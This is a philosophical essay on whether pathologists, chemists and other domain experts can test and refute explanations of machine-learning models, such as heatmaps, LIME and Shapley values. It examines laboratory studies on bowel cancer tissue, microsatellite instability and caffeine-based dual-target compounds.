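Boge and Mosig also propose a "hypothesis-centric" view of machine learning. Every learning algorithm has built-in assumptions about which patterns to prefer, and good results on one collection of data do not show that those assumptions will suit other data. They suggest assessing whether an algorithm suits a problem by testing an explanation of its output in an experiment. Developers could even train a network to produce maps that fit a testable hypothesis, though this might make its predictions less accurate. Boge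 and Mosig admit that somebody would still have to find a testable explanation. They also exclude the social sciences, since people may change their behaviour when they know it can be predicted. Their account therefore probably would not cover a bank's model of its borrowers.

The second premise is right that experiments should settle the question, but experiments need experts too. Someone has to read the stain, and Innani and colleagues mention that experts vary in how they label features such as gland architecture. An instrument cannot always replace the expert, because some medical categories, such as tumour grade, depend on what pathologists see.

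The two sides differ mostly over what to ask the expert. Asking "Does this map make sense?" encourages a pathologist to think of a story that fits. A pathologist can answer "Are there tumour cells at this spot?" without seeing the map, and a colleague or a different stain could contradict the answer. Innani and colleagues offer an alternative to both abandoning explanations and removing the expert's verdict. They keep the verdict but accept it only with evidence from the model.

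### What domain experts know and where they go wrong

The best reason to let domain experts refute explanations is that they know things the developers do not. Plass and colleagues mention a model for recognising melanoma whose predictions were associated with surgical ink on the skin. A dermatologist who saw a map highlighting the ink would know that it was not a sign of cancer. But this knowledge mostly covers what is visible. Plass and colleagues also list hidden influences on tissue classifiers, such as the patient's age, the date of preparation and the scanner, which a pathologist may be unable to recognise in a map. An expert's agreement can also be less independent than it seems. If the same pathologists labelled the training images, they may find the network's explanations sensible because it learned from their judgements.

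Responsibility is a weaker reason. Plass and colleagues think explanations should help a pathologist who disagrees with an AI system decide whether to follow it. However, Durán and Jongsma point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. They later added, in *Response to our reviewers* (2021), that doctors should at least be able to assess whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. This seems a fair minimum, and it means that doctors should be able to raise doubts and see test results, but need not be able to carry out every test themselves.

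Another reason is that explanations need outside criticism. Rival method experts could supply some of it, but they may share the makers' blind spots. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. A method expert might carefully check the mathematics of a heatmap without considering whether inflamed tissue would produce the same colours.

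However, experts may reject a true discovery. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a type 2 diabetes study in which Klein and colleagues trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Medical thinking about the disease has centred on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network focused on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. If the researchers had rated its explanations by their agreement with accepted knowledge, the explanations would have received lower ratings.

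Instead, the researchers used the explanations to choose what to measure, such as the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass index. This is good evidence of a difference in the tissue. That fat cells damage the islets remains a hypothesis, and the result does not show that the network used the distance to make its predictions. Specialists would have been right to doubt the explanation at first, but their doubt would not have refuted it.

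Experts may also accept an explanation that is plausible but false. Plass and colleagues warn that ambiguous explanations can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects. They add that someone could deliberately win trust by attributing a decision to a feature that sounds acceptable but had nothing to do with it. Oh replies that human experts are just as prone to this bias when they explain their own judgements, and that we don't respond by replacing them with fixed rules. That is true, but it is a reason to test the experts' explanations as well. Oh also calls for systematic validation of AI explanations.

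Finally, even a pathologist who correctly finds healthy tissue in a red area may not know whether the network or the map is at fault. This is the Duhem problem again, and knowing more about tissue will not solve it.

### Dividing the work between two kinds of expert

No one person needs to have all this knowledge. Páez observes that in the sciences people expect a novice to become an expert eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a machine-learning model to become a computer scientist. Durán and Jongsma agree with one of their critics that requiring doctors to be programmers too would be "over-demanding". They recommend close collaboration between clinicians and informatics experts instead.

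For the tissue classifier, a method expert could first write down what the red areas are supposed to mean and which patterns the method is known to produce by itself. A pathologist could then suggest other readings and check what is in the tissue, while the method expert checks how the network reacts when the image changes. The pathologist can also help test the network's reactions. Plass and colleagues want interfaces that let pathologists ask "what if" questions and see how the model responds, for instance by removing a group of cells from the image. A method expert would still have to rule out that the model was reacting to the edit itself rather than to the missing cells.

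The main weakness of this arrangement is that the pathologist has to take the method expert's word for whether the map is faithful. She can reduce this dependence by choosing, say, 30 slides and asking the method expert to write down, for each one, whether the label will change when the red area is hidden. She can then count the mistakes without following the mathematics. She can also ask for a method expert who does not work for the developer.

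If the work is divided in this way, a domain expert does not have to be able to refute every part of an explanation. It is enough that someone independent can refute each part and that the expert knows which parts she must check. A hospital could meet this weaker requirement. The arrangement fails when the developers never separate the claims, because the pathologist does not know what she is endorsing.

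### Whether reliability is enough

Durán and Jongsma question whether doctors need explanations of AI at all. They defend "computational reliabilism", which Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that people can have good reason to believe a result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can see how the process works. Their argument is roughly as follows:

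1. A heatmap comes from a second algorithm, which is itself opaque to the user.
2. A third algorithm that explained the second would be opaque too, so explanations of this kind never remove the opacity.
3. A belief can be justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
4. People can find out whether an algorithm is such a process without looking inside it.
5. Therefore, doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without an explanation.

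They imagine a program that calculates doses for chemotherapy. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right if the program is reliable, because

P(next result is trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next result is trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

The evidence for reliability comes from "reliability indicators". The original four are checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results survive changes to the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Experts therefore keep a role, but they help to assess the algorithm rather than an explanation of it.

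*Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of reliabilism, contrasts it with the demand to see inside an algorithm. Its example is an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Access to the algorithm's inner workings would seem to justify believing its labels, whereas under reliabilism the algorithm would count as unreliable. The example shows why seeing how a process works is not enough, since an unreliable process can also be transparent.

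The regress in the first two premises shows that nobody should trust a heatmap just because it looks appealing. It threatens explanations less than it appears to, because if a good record can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method. Oh uses reliabilism this way, as a reason to accept explanation methods that have passed suitable tests. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also noticed an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's paper, which says that reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for reliability.

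A more serious difficulty is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that assesses how severe a patient's cancer is. It has learned that people from a neighbourhood with a toxic factory tend to have more dangerous cancers, so it gives them a more serious diagnosis when a scan is unclear. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep giving these diagnoses, and some patients will have unnecessary operations. Such overtreatment is hard to notice because removing a tumour that would never have caused harm looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the problem. A correct explanation might reveal it sooner, because a doctor who knew that the algorithm used the neighbourhood would have a reason to recheck it when the factory closed.

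Boge and Mosig make the same point more generally. Robustness analysis depends on varying the conditions, but without some idea of what a network has learned, scientists can hardly tell which variations matter. They compare this with lithium, which trials have shown to work for bipolar disorder although nobody knows how. Each of several proposed mechanisms might produce the benefit or only a side effect, and knowing which would help researchers improve the treatment. But the example also supports the other side, because doctors prescribe lithium without that knowledge.

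Evidence suggests that AI can earn trust in a similar way. Boge and Mosig cite a Swedish trial of mammography screening with more than 80,000 participants, in which AI support led to a similar rate of cancer detection with 44% less work for the people reading the images. They accept that some systems tested in randomised trials may perform stably for a long time, and that how much explanation a system needs varies by case. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, classed explainability as recommended but not mandatory for AI-based biomarkers. The panel considered accuracy and performance on new data essential.

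Durán and Jongsma also limit their own conclusion by noting that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. If a reliable algorithm indicates that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, two doctors who both put safety first may act differently. One may give antibiotics immediately, and the other may wait for symptoms because of the side effects. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives only defeasible reasons, which further evidence can override.

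Reliability may therefore be enough to justify using a diagnostic tool without explanations, under the conditions in which people have tested it. But it does not justify accepting untested explanations. Developers who show a heatmap next to each diagnosis are also claiming that it shows which parts of the image influenced the model, and the accuracy of the diagnoses does not support that claim.

### Whether a false detail refutes an explanation

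Another challenge is that an explanation may be useful even if parts of it are false. Hempel required the statements in an explanation to be true, a condition called factivity. Páez defends this condition for science, because otherwise Ptolemy's theory that the sun circles the earth would count as a genuine explanation. But he thinks many machine-learning models are too opaque for anyone to meet it, so he proposes that XAI should aim at understanding instead. Many philosophers think understanding requires only the central claims to be true, or perhaps none of them.

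Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses a similar idea to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. In his reconstruction, critics of methods such as LIME argue that:

1. The explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It does not always give the same answers as the original either.
3. A model with both of these faults probably does not provide significant understanding.
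4. Therefore, these explanations do not provide significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn much from models with both faults. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law is accurate enough under many conditions and shows that the forces between molecules make little difference there. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists have used a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefits of sharing.

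Fleisher argues that LIME idealises in the same ways. Its formula is simple enough to understand. It greys out parts of the image to flag them as making no important difference, and it considers only small changes to the input, which are often the ones a user cares about. These features do not prove that an explanation is good, since a simple model can be wrong. He says people should judge such models as they judge scientific ones, by their fit with observations, their predictions and their theoretical virtues. He concedes that many current uses of XAI may not meet this standard, partly because different methods often disagree.

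If this is right, a pathologist cannot refute a LIME explanation by pointing out that the network does not add up weighted features. But she can refute the claim that the greyed-out parts make no important difference, if small changes to them change the label. An idealised explanation is still testable as long as its users know which claims to take literally, as chemists know at which pressures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate. If the developers decide only after a claim has failed that it was an idealisation, they are rescuing it in the way that Popper wanted to forbid.

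Oh asks for something similar, called "bounded factivity", which means that an explanation should be true within limits its authors state openly. Oh admits that nobody has yet turned this into measurable criteria, and that the argument rests mainly on the diabetes study. Without measurable criteria, a domain expert usually depends on a method expert to say where the limits are.

Páez may also be giving up truth too readily. We may be unable to give a complete and true account of a large network, but "if this region is covered, the label changes" is a claim about the same network that is either true or false. Some purposes also require truth. Fleisher gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant it refused them a loan because their income was too low. If the decision depended on something else, the bank has not given the applicant the reason they were owed. The explanation can idealise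 the exact weight of income in the formula, but it must be true that income led to the refusal.

### Contesting a decision

People often want explanations so that they can challenge a decision, which is a different aim from refuting the explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows how much the two aims can differ. It distinguishes contesting a decision, which people do when they think it was wrong, from recourse, in which they accept that the decision was correct and try to change their circumstances.

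It can be wrong in more than one sense. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x will repay a loan, and suppose that the bank lends when this is above a threshold τ. The bank doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate p̂ and the features x̃ in its records. There are then three decisions to compare:

- The normatively correct decision is to lend if the applicant will in fact repay.
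- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances, and the applicant rightly finds this absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near this applicant. But it may be wrong about a slightly different applicant and right about this one. Most models make errors somewhere, so an error nearby is not enough to overturn the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for anchors. All these results assume that the person's intuition is correct, and if it isn't, the conflict doesn't show that the model is wrong.

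They identify three kinds of evidence that can be sufficient:

- The bank's records are wrong, and the model would have approved the loan with the correct information.
- There is relevant information that the model never considered, such as early drafts that show a student did not cheat in an essay.
- Other models, which the developers could just as well have chosen, give a different answer.

A simple calculation illustrates the last kind. Suppose developers train 100 models in the same way, varying only choices where they had no reason to prefer one option, and 70 of the models reject an applicant while 30 approve. If the epistemically correct decision is to approve, 70 are wrong, and if it is to reject, 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The calculation assumes that the applicant's features are recorded correctly, and it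 does not show which models are right.

All three kinds of evidence have counterparts in pathology. The laboratory may have mixed up two slides, a genetic test may contradict the network, or equally accurate networks may disagree about the same image. A pathologist can use any of this evidence without refuting a heatmap. Innani and colleagues accordingly treat contestability as a property of the workflow. A pathologist should be able to override an AI system's suggested grade for a tumour, record the disagreement and trigger a review. She could be right to override the grade even if the explanation is faithful, for example when a heatmap correctly shows that the network relied on a blemish.

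Explanations can still help people decide what to investigate. If tests confirm that a network relies on a scanner artefact, a hospital has reason to review every diagnosis from that scanner, even though some will be correct. But patients can hardly discover such a flaw themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that assessing a model's reliability takes statistical and computational expertise that people subject to its decisions usually lack, and assigns the task to the developers and the authorities that use the model. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for a second biopsy, which may settle the matter without an explanation of the network.

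## Laboratory tests of explanations on the original sample

Boge and Mosig take their demand for an experimental test from Schuhmacher and colleagues, who carried one out on bowel tissue. Axel Mosig led the tissue study and co-wrote both papers that recommend its approach, so the two groups are not independent.

### From the image back to the tissue

An ordinary classifier f takes data x and returns a label y = f(x). The data come from a measurement on a physical object, which Schuhmacher and colleagues call the primary experiment. In pathology, the object is a thin slice of tissue and x is an image of it. The framework then works as follows:

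1. The laboratory measures the sample and records which sample it was.
2. The developers extend the model so that f(x) = (y, h), where h is an output that a person can inspect, such as a map over the image.
3. Somebody who knows the subject proposes a hypothesis that connects h with the sample, for example that the active parts of the map are tumour.
4. From this hypothesis, they work out what a different measurement on the same sample should show.
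5. The laboratory makes that measurement, called the secondary experiment, and compares the result with the prediction.

The explanation is the hypothesis in step 3, which is a sentence about tissue. Schuhmacher and colleagues still expect a human expert to understand it.

The hypothesis has to concern the sample because a claim about the image can only be checked against data the network already had. Boge and Mosig point out that testing in machine learning normally uses only existing data. If all the images share some peculiarity, testing on more of them will not reveal it. They add that a stained image contains no direct evidence of the mutations that drive a tumour, so looking at it again is of limited use. They also allow the secondary experiment to use a relevantly similar specimen instead of the original.

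The basic definition leaves open how h and y are related. The model could compute the map and the label quite separately, and a true hypothesis about the map would then reveal nothing about the label. Schuhmacher and colleagues therefore define a stronger, "intermediary" version, in which the model computes the label from h alone:

h = f(x), then y = g(h)

A heatmap made after training does not meet this condition. It is computed from the trained model M and the input x, as h = g(M, x), and the model does not use it to reach its answer. Maps that come from inside a model can also fail the condition. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) reports that attention maps, which show how heavily a network weights each part of a slide, often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction.

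The intermediary version removes part of the Duhem problem. The model computes its answer from the map alone, so nobody has to assume that the map played a role. But the first step, from x to h, is still a large neural network that nobody can interpret. A spot on the map may be active because of the tissue at that spot or because of something next to it, and a stain cannot show which.

### How the network learned to draw a map

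Schuhmacher and colleagues used samples from 100 patients with bowel cancer and 100 tumour-free samples, from a German registry study. They used half of each group for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final test. The primary experiment used infrared microscopy, which measures how strongly each point of the tissue absorbs infrared light at 427 wavenumbers, giving a chemical fingerprint for every pixel. The method needs no dye, so it leaves the slice unchanged and the laboratory can stain it afterwards.

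Their network, CompSegNet, turns a patch of the infrared image about 1.1 millimetres wide into an activation map of the same size, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A final unit averages the map over the pixels that contain tissue. If a is this average, the output is

σ(a) = a/α if a ≤ α

σ(a) = 1 if α < a ≤ α + β

σ(a) = (1 − a)/(1 − α − β) if a > α + β

with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9. Training pushes the output towards 1 for patches from cancer samples and towards 0 for cancer-free ones, and a separate penalty discourages any activation in cancer-free tissue. The network can only succeed by activating pixels that look like something found in cancer samples and nowhere else. The last line of the formula is there because a network could otherwise mark every cancer patch as tumour from edge to edge. The label comes from the map, so this is an intermediary explanation.

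The network was trained without pixel-level tumour labels, but its training did use some information about location. A pathologist had examined stained versions of the cancer slices and marked regions with at least 20% tumour-related tissue, and the training patches came from these regions. The later test used the same kind of stain. This provided a new measurement compared with the infrared image, but the stain had already helped determine which patches were used for training.

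### Three stained sections

The hypothesis was that activation corresponds to "tumor and associated structures". To test it, the team stained three tissue sections from the test group with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes of pathology. A pathologist then outlined the tumour-associated regions, and software aligned the outlines with the infrared map. The outlines were deliberately broad and included connective tissue and immune cells around the tumour, even where there were no tumour cells, provided that such tissue does not occur in tumour-free sections.

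The team measured agreement with the Dice score. If A is the activated area and B the area that the pathologist outlined, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Schuhmacher and colleagues report in their 2021 preprint that all three sections scored above 0.5, which they call good agreement.

The researchers counted a pixel as activated if its value exceeded 0.628. They had chosen this cut-off beforehand on other samples, so they could not adjust it to suit the three test sections. But they did not name a Dice score that would have counted as a failure, so "above 0.5" only describes the result and does not show that the hypothesis passed a test.

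It is also hard to tell how good a score of 0.5 is, because the score depends on how much of the section is tumour. The following maps are invented, for a section in which the pathologist has outlined 40% of the tissue:

| Map | Share of tissue activated | Share of activated area inside the outline | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the outline exactly | 40% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Covers half of the outlined area and nothing else | 20% | 100% | 0.67 |
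| Covers the whole section | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Covers a third of the outlined area and nothing else | 13% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Covers half of the section at random | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |

A map that coloured in the whole section would score above 0.5 here, as it would whenever the outline covered more than a third of the tissue. The score alone is therefore weak evidence. The activated areas consistently lay inside the outlined ones, which is better evidence because a random map or a map of the whole section would have spilled over into healthy tissue. If the team had predicted in advance that at least 90% of the activated area would lie inside the outline, the hypothesis would have faced a real risk of being refuted and, judging by their description, would probably have survived.

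Three sections is a small sample, though, and the result does not support every version of the hypothesis. Ruhr-Universität Bochum states in its press release, *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022), that the activation corresponds "exactly" to the tumour regions. This claim is much easier to refute than the paper's version, and it was false on these three sections unless every mismatch was the pathologist's mistake.

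### Who or what was to blame for the mismatches

In every mismatch, the pathologist had outlined an area that the network left inactive. Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest that this may be at least partly due to the practical limits of drawing such outlines. The slides used for infrared microscopy also give a poorer picture after staining, which made the outlines harder to draw.

In terms of the Duhem problem, the team is defending the hypothesis by questioning the auxiliary assumption that the stain and its reading are sound. They may well be right, since a generous outline around a tumour will enclose some tissue that does not belong to it, which would produce this kind of mismatch. But Popper would ask for a further test, and the team's follow-up was not quite one, because the infrared spectra it compared, from activated and inactive areas within the outline, came from the primary experiment.

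Another possible explanation follows from the formula for σ. The network's score for a cancer patch reaches its maximum once the average activation passes 5%, so marking more tissue doesn't improve it. In a patch where a fifth of the tissue is tumour-related, the network could leave almost three quarters of that tissue unmarked without lowering its score. The map may fall short of the tumour's edge because training never rewarded the network for reaching it. A second network, which the team trained on stained images with α set to 0.4, fits this explanation. It had to activate much more of each patch, and in two of three test images it marked too much tissue instead of too little. This is only weak evidence, because the two networks also differed in their training data and type of image.

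Two simple experiments could decide between these explanations. A pathologist could apply a stain that picks out tumour cells to the areas inside the outline that the network left inactive. If there are no tumour cells, the outline was too large, and if there are many, the network missed them. A method expert could retrain the infrared network with a higher α and see whether the active areas grow. The pathologist can do the first experiment without knowing about σ, but would probably not think of the second.

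The result also depended on one pathologist's reading of the stain. It would have helped to have a second pathologist outline the same three sections. If two pathologists typically reach a Dice score of only 0.7 with each other, a map cannot be expected to score higher, and 0.6 is a good score.

Some tests would rely less on visual judgment. Schuhmacher and colleagues propose cutting out the activated areas with a laser and sequencing their DNA. If the hypothesis is right, these areas should contain more of the mutations that cells acquire during life than the inactive areas do. Boge and Mosig (2024) suggest staining for the products of known cancer genes. They also see a use for such tests in everyday practice. If a hospital doubts a particular diagnosis, perhaps because its laboratory prepares slides differently, it can test the explanation on that patient's tissue. Radiology has no tissue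 slice to test, but Schuhmacher and colleagues note that doctors can instead examine the patient further and compare the findings with what the hypothesis predicts.

### A comparison that was not a laboratory test

The CompSegNet network for stained images was trained on 100,000 small images taken from 86 slides. The team tested it on three large images from the registry study and compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to a different network they had trained on the same small images. The average Dice score was 0.58 for CompSegNet and 0.54 for relevance propagation.

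Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge that the stained images cannot serve as a secondary experiment in this case, because they were the network's input. A pathologist outlined the tumour on the same images, so the two scores measure how well each map agrees with an expert's reading of the input, which is closer to plausibility than to a test against the sample.

The difference of 0.04, an average over three images, is also too small to support a strong conclusion. The team chose the cut-off for relevance propagation that gave the best score on those same images, which favours that method. But they also simplified the method by leaving out some of the network's connections, which may have harmed it. They conclude only that both approaches can produce a useful map, which is all the evidence supports.

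### Microsatellite instability and use-novel predictions

Everyone already agrees on what a tumour is, so the bowel study could not reveal anything new about cancer. Boge and Mosig (2025) count its explanation as one of the model, not of the disease. They then look for explanations that concern the world, draw on knowledge of the subject and undergo a further test.

Their next case also involves bowel cancer. Microsatellites are short stretches of DNA in which the same few letters repeat. Cells easily make mistakes when copying them, and a repair system normally corrects these mistakes. If the genes for that system are defective, the mistakes pile up, and the tumour is called microsatellite unstable. Some of the damaged genes produce proteins that the immune system treats as foreign, so immune cells move into the tumour. Doctors need to know whether a tumour is unstable because, according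 to *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (Niehues, Quirke and colleagues, 2023), this is the strongest predictor of whether immunotherapy will work. The paper also reports that in 2022 European regulators approved the first program for detecting instability from ordinary stained slides. Such programs are now fairly accurate. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies in which they found 90% of the unstable tumours and correctly identified 86% of the others as stable.

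*Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology* (Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues, 2023) presents one of these networks, which produces eight heatmaps for each slide. Boge and Mosig report that the highlighted patterns matched what one would expect from the known mechanism. For example, one map highlighted mucus-rich areas, which are causally linked to microsatellite instability.

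Boge and Mosig argue that this agreement is not a successful test of the explanation. Following a distinction from the philosopher John Worrall, they count a prediction as use-novel if it played no part in devising the hypothesis it is supposed to test. People could interpret the mucus map only because they already knew that mucus goes with this type of tumour. They used that link to construct the explanation, so finding it in the map cannot also confirm the explanation.

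Boge and Mosig add that the heatmaps could have led to use-novel predictions only if they had pointed to factors missing from the accepted mechanism. This seems too strict, given an example in their own 2024 paper. That paper discusses the similar network by Niehues and colleagues, whose heatmaps for unstable tumours tended to highlight poorly formed glands surrounded by tissue full of immune cells. Boge and Mosig suggested staining those areas for immune cells, or cutting them out and measuring which genes were active. The idea that immune cells matter is old, but nobody knows what a stain will show in the highlighted areas of a particular slide before applying it. The result would be use-novel evidence for the hypothesis that this network's highlighted areas contain immune cells. It would not be new evidence about the causes of microsatellite instability, but Boge and Mosig may have meant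 evidence of that kind.

*Deep learning for dual detection of microsatellite instability and POLE mutations* (2024) reports a finding that comes close to such a test. A classifier that had learned to recognise microsatellite-instable tumours also picked out tumours with mutations in POLE, the gene for an enzyme that copies DNA. These tumours usually have an intact repair system, but they too accumulate many mutations and tend to attract immune cells. One would therefore expect the classifier to pick them out if it relies on signs of the immune reaction, but not if it relies on a feature peculiar to the repair defect. A genetic test shows which tumours have the mutation, independently of the heatmaps. The two kinds of tumour may share other visible features, so the result does not show that the classifier relies on immune cells in particular, but a hypothesis based on the heatmaps could have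 failed here.

### Caffeine in compounds with two targets

The case that Boge and Mosig consider most successful comes from drug research. A drug usually works by binding to a particular protein, its target. Some compounds act on two targets, and chemists want to know what makes this possible. In *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) studied compounds that act on both monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and related substances, and the adenosine A2A receptor. Both proteins are targets for drugs against nervous system diseases.

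They trained a model made of many decision trees to distinguish 52 compounds known to act on both targets from 5,498 known to act on only one. Its only input was the structure of each molecule, described as a list of small groups of neighbouring atoms. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 95%. On a different pair of targets, this dropped to 48%, no better than guessing, so what the model had learned was specific to the original pair.

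Feldmann and colleagues then computed Shapley values to find out which groups of atoms mattered. They took the five groups with the highest values from each dual-target compound that the model had classified correctly, and kept the ten that came up most often. When they drew these ten groups back onto the molecules, several joined up. In one compound, seven overlapping groups formed the structure of caffeine. The method returned only fragments, but a chemist can recognise the molecule from them without knowing how the method works.

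The resulting hypothesis is that a caffeine structure makes compounds of a certain kind act on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues' own data fit this hypothesis reasonably well, but they cannot test it because the hypothesis came from the same data. Caffeine occurs in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds and in 135 of the 5,498 others, so about 17% of the compounds with caffeine were known to act on both targets, compared with about 0.5% of those without it.

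To test the hypothesis, Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and, according to Boge and Mosig, found experiments that Pretorius and colleagues had published in 2008. In these experiments, a broad class of caffeine-based molecules, clearly distinct from those in the model's data, acted on both proteins. The experiments were thirteen years older than the hypothesis, but a prediction is use-novel as long as nobody used the result to arrive at the hypothesis.

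Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. The evidence is good, but it does not go quite that far, for several reasons:

- The 2008 experiments were on variants of caffeine. They show that molecules with this structure can act on both targets, but not that similar molecules without it would fail to.
- A search for supporting studies is more likely to find successes than failures, because chemists seldom publish long lists of compounds that did nothing.
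- The data reflect what chemists chose to test. If they already suspected that caffeine derivatives might act on both proteins, they would have tested those derivatives on both, and other compounds on only one. The model could then have learned the habits of chemists as well as the properties of molecules.

The model classified nearly all of the 135 caffeine-containing compounds labeled single-target as dual-target. Feldmann and colleagues point out that many of these may never have been tested on the second protein, and they found published reports of weak activity on it for 17 of them. This slightly supports the hypothesis, since some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been correct predictions.

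A good test would be to measure how each of the other 118 compounds acts on the second protein. The laboratory would first write down what share of them should be active if the hypothesis is true, and would also test a similar number of compounds without caffeine. Boge and Mosig recommend such a comparison, as well as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether it still acts on both proteins. A pharmacologist could carry out these measurements and refute the hypothesis without knowing what a Shapley value is. However, a negative result would not show whether the model had relied on caffeine.

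### More recent attempts

Experiments like these were still uncommon in 2024, when Boge and Mosig reviewed recent work in pathology. They found several studies whose explanations a laboratory could have tested, but noted that nobody had done so systematically. Some research still relies on expert inspection. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues generated artificial tissue images that show what a network associates with each type of tissue, and asked four pathologists to name what they saw. This can show whether the images are recognisable, but involves no new measurement on a sample.

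Rafsanjani, Dooney and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMER-S*, did compare an explanation with a separate laboratory measurement. They worked with two human bowel tumours that other researchers had grown in mice, one sensitive to chemotherapy and the other less so. The mice had received chemotherapy, a drug that makes cells more likely to die, both or neither. Rafsanjani and colleagues trained a network to tell the two tumours apart from infrared images like those in the Bochum study. It gives each of the 230,400 spectra in an image a weight aₖ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes

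z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

where hₖ is the network's internal description of spectrum k. The label depends on z alone. This is not quite an intermediary explanation in Schuhmacher and colleagues' sense, because the map shows only the weights, and the same weights with different descriptions could lead to a different label.

Rafsanjani and colleagues took the 5% of spectra with the highest weights and asked whether they had biological meaning. An earlier study of the same mouse tumours had measured Puma and Bim, two proteins that promote cell death. The team compared these measurements with the strength of several infrared bands that proteins produce. In the less sensitive tumour, a band called Amide I had a correlation of 0.89 with Puma. In the sensitive tumour, that correlation was −0.37, while a different band, Amide III, had a correlation of 0.77 with Puma.

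The team concludes that the results validate the biological relevance of the bands, but that the bands' meaning depends heavily on context. That is possible, since the two tumours may respond to treatment differently, but appealing to context also protects a hypothesis from refutation. The team compared several bands and many ratios of bands with two proteins in two tumours, so some strong correlations will occur by chance. They did not say beforehand which band should follow which protein, or in which direction.

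Another of their checks has a similar weakness. A program that groups similar spectra sorted the highly weighted ones almost perfectly by the treatment the mouse had received, with an agreement of 0.994 out of 1. However, the team had tried many settings and kept the one that agreed best with the treatments. The check also used only 20 images, two to three for each combination of tumour and treatment, so the program may partly have been grouping spectra from the same slice.

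The network may also have learned to recognise the patient rather than sensitivity to chemotherapy, because the study used only two tumours and all the "sensitive" images came from one patient. A cancer biologist could raise this objection without knowing anything about attention weights, and could propose repeating the study with tumours from many patients. The protein comparison could then be a proper test if the team stated a prediction in advance, such as that Amide I will rise with Puma in every tumour. That prediction would have failed in one of the two existing tumours.

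## Tests of explanations against the model's own behaviour

Nobody needs a laboratory to test a claim about what a network relies on. Anyone who can run the network can work out from the explanation what it should output on certain inputs, run it on them and compare. Let f(x) be the tissue classifier's score for cancer. If irregular nuclei raise the score, then

f(image with irregular nuclei) > f(same image with regular nuclei)

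If the score stays the same or falls, either the explanation is wrong or the two images also differed in something else that affects the network. A computer can repeat this comparison thousands of times, whereas a secondary experiment takes time and uses up tissue.

### Intuition and sanity checks

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised researchers for relying on intuition instead of deriving testable predictions. For example, people who see a heatmap highlighting a cat's ears conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears, but the heatmap would be convincing even if it reflected nothing in the network. They advise researchers to be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

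They also show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis. Their example concerns neurons, the single units of a network, that respond to one feature, such as curves:

- "These neurons are the foundation of how the network works" rules out nothing, because "foundation" has no clear meaning here.
- "If such neurons matter, the network should contain some" could be false, but the neurons could also exist without doing anything useful.
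- "Switching them off will make the network less accurate" predicts the result of an experiment.
- "Switching off neurons for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and most of all for the most selective neurons" predicts much more. Leavitt and Morcos add a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by combinations of neurons. Switching off such a combination should then do more damage.

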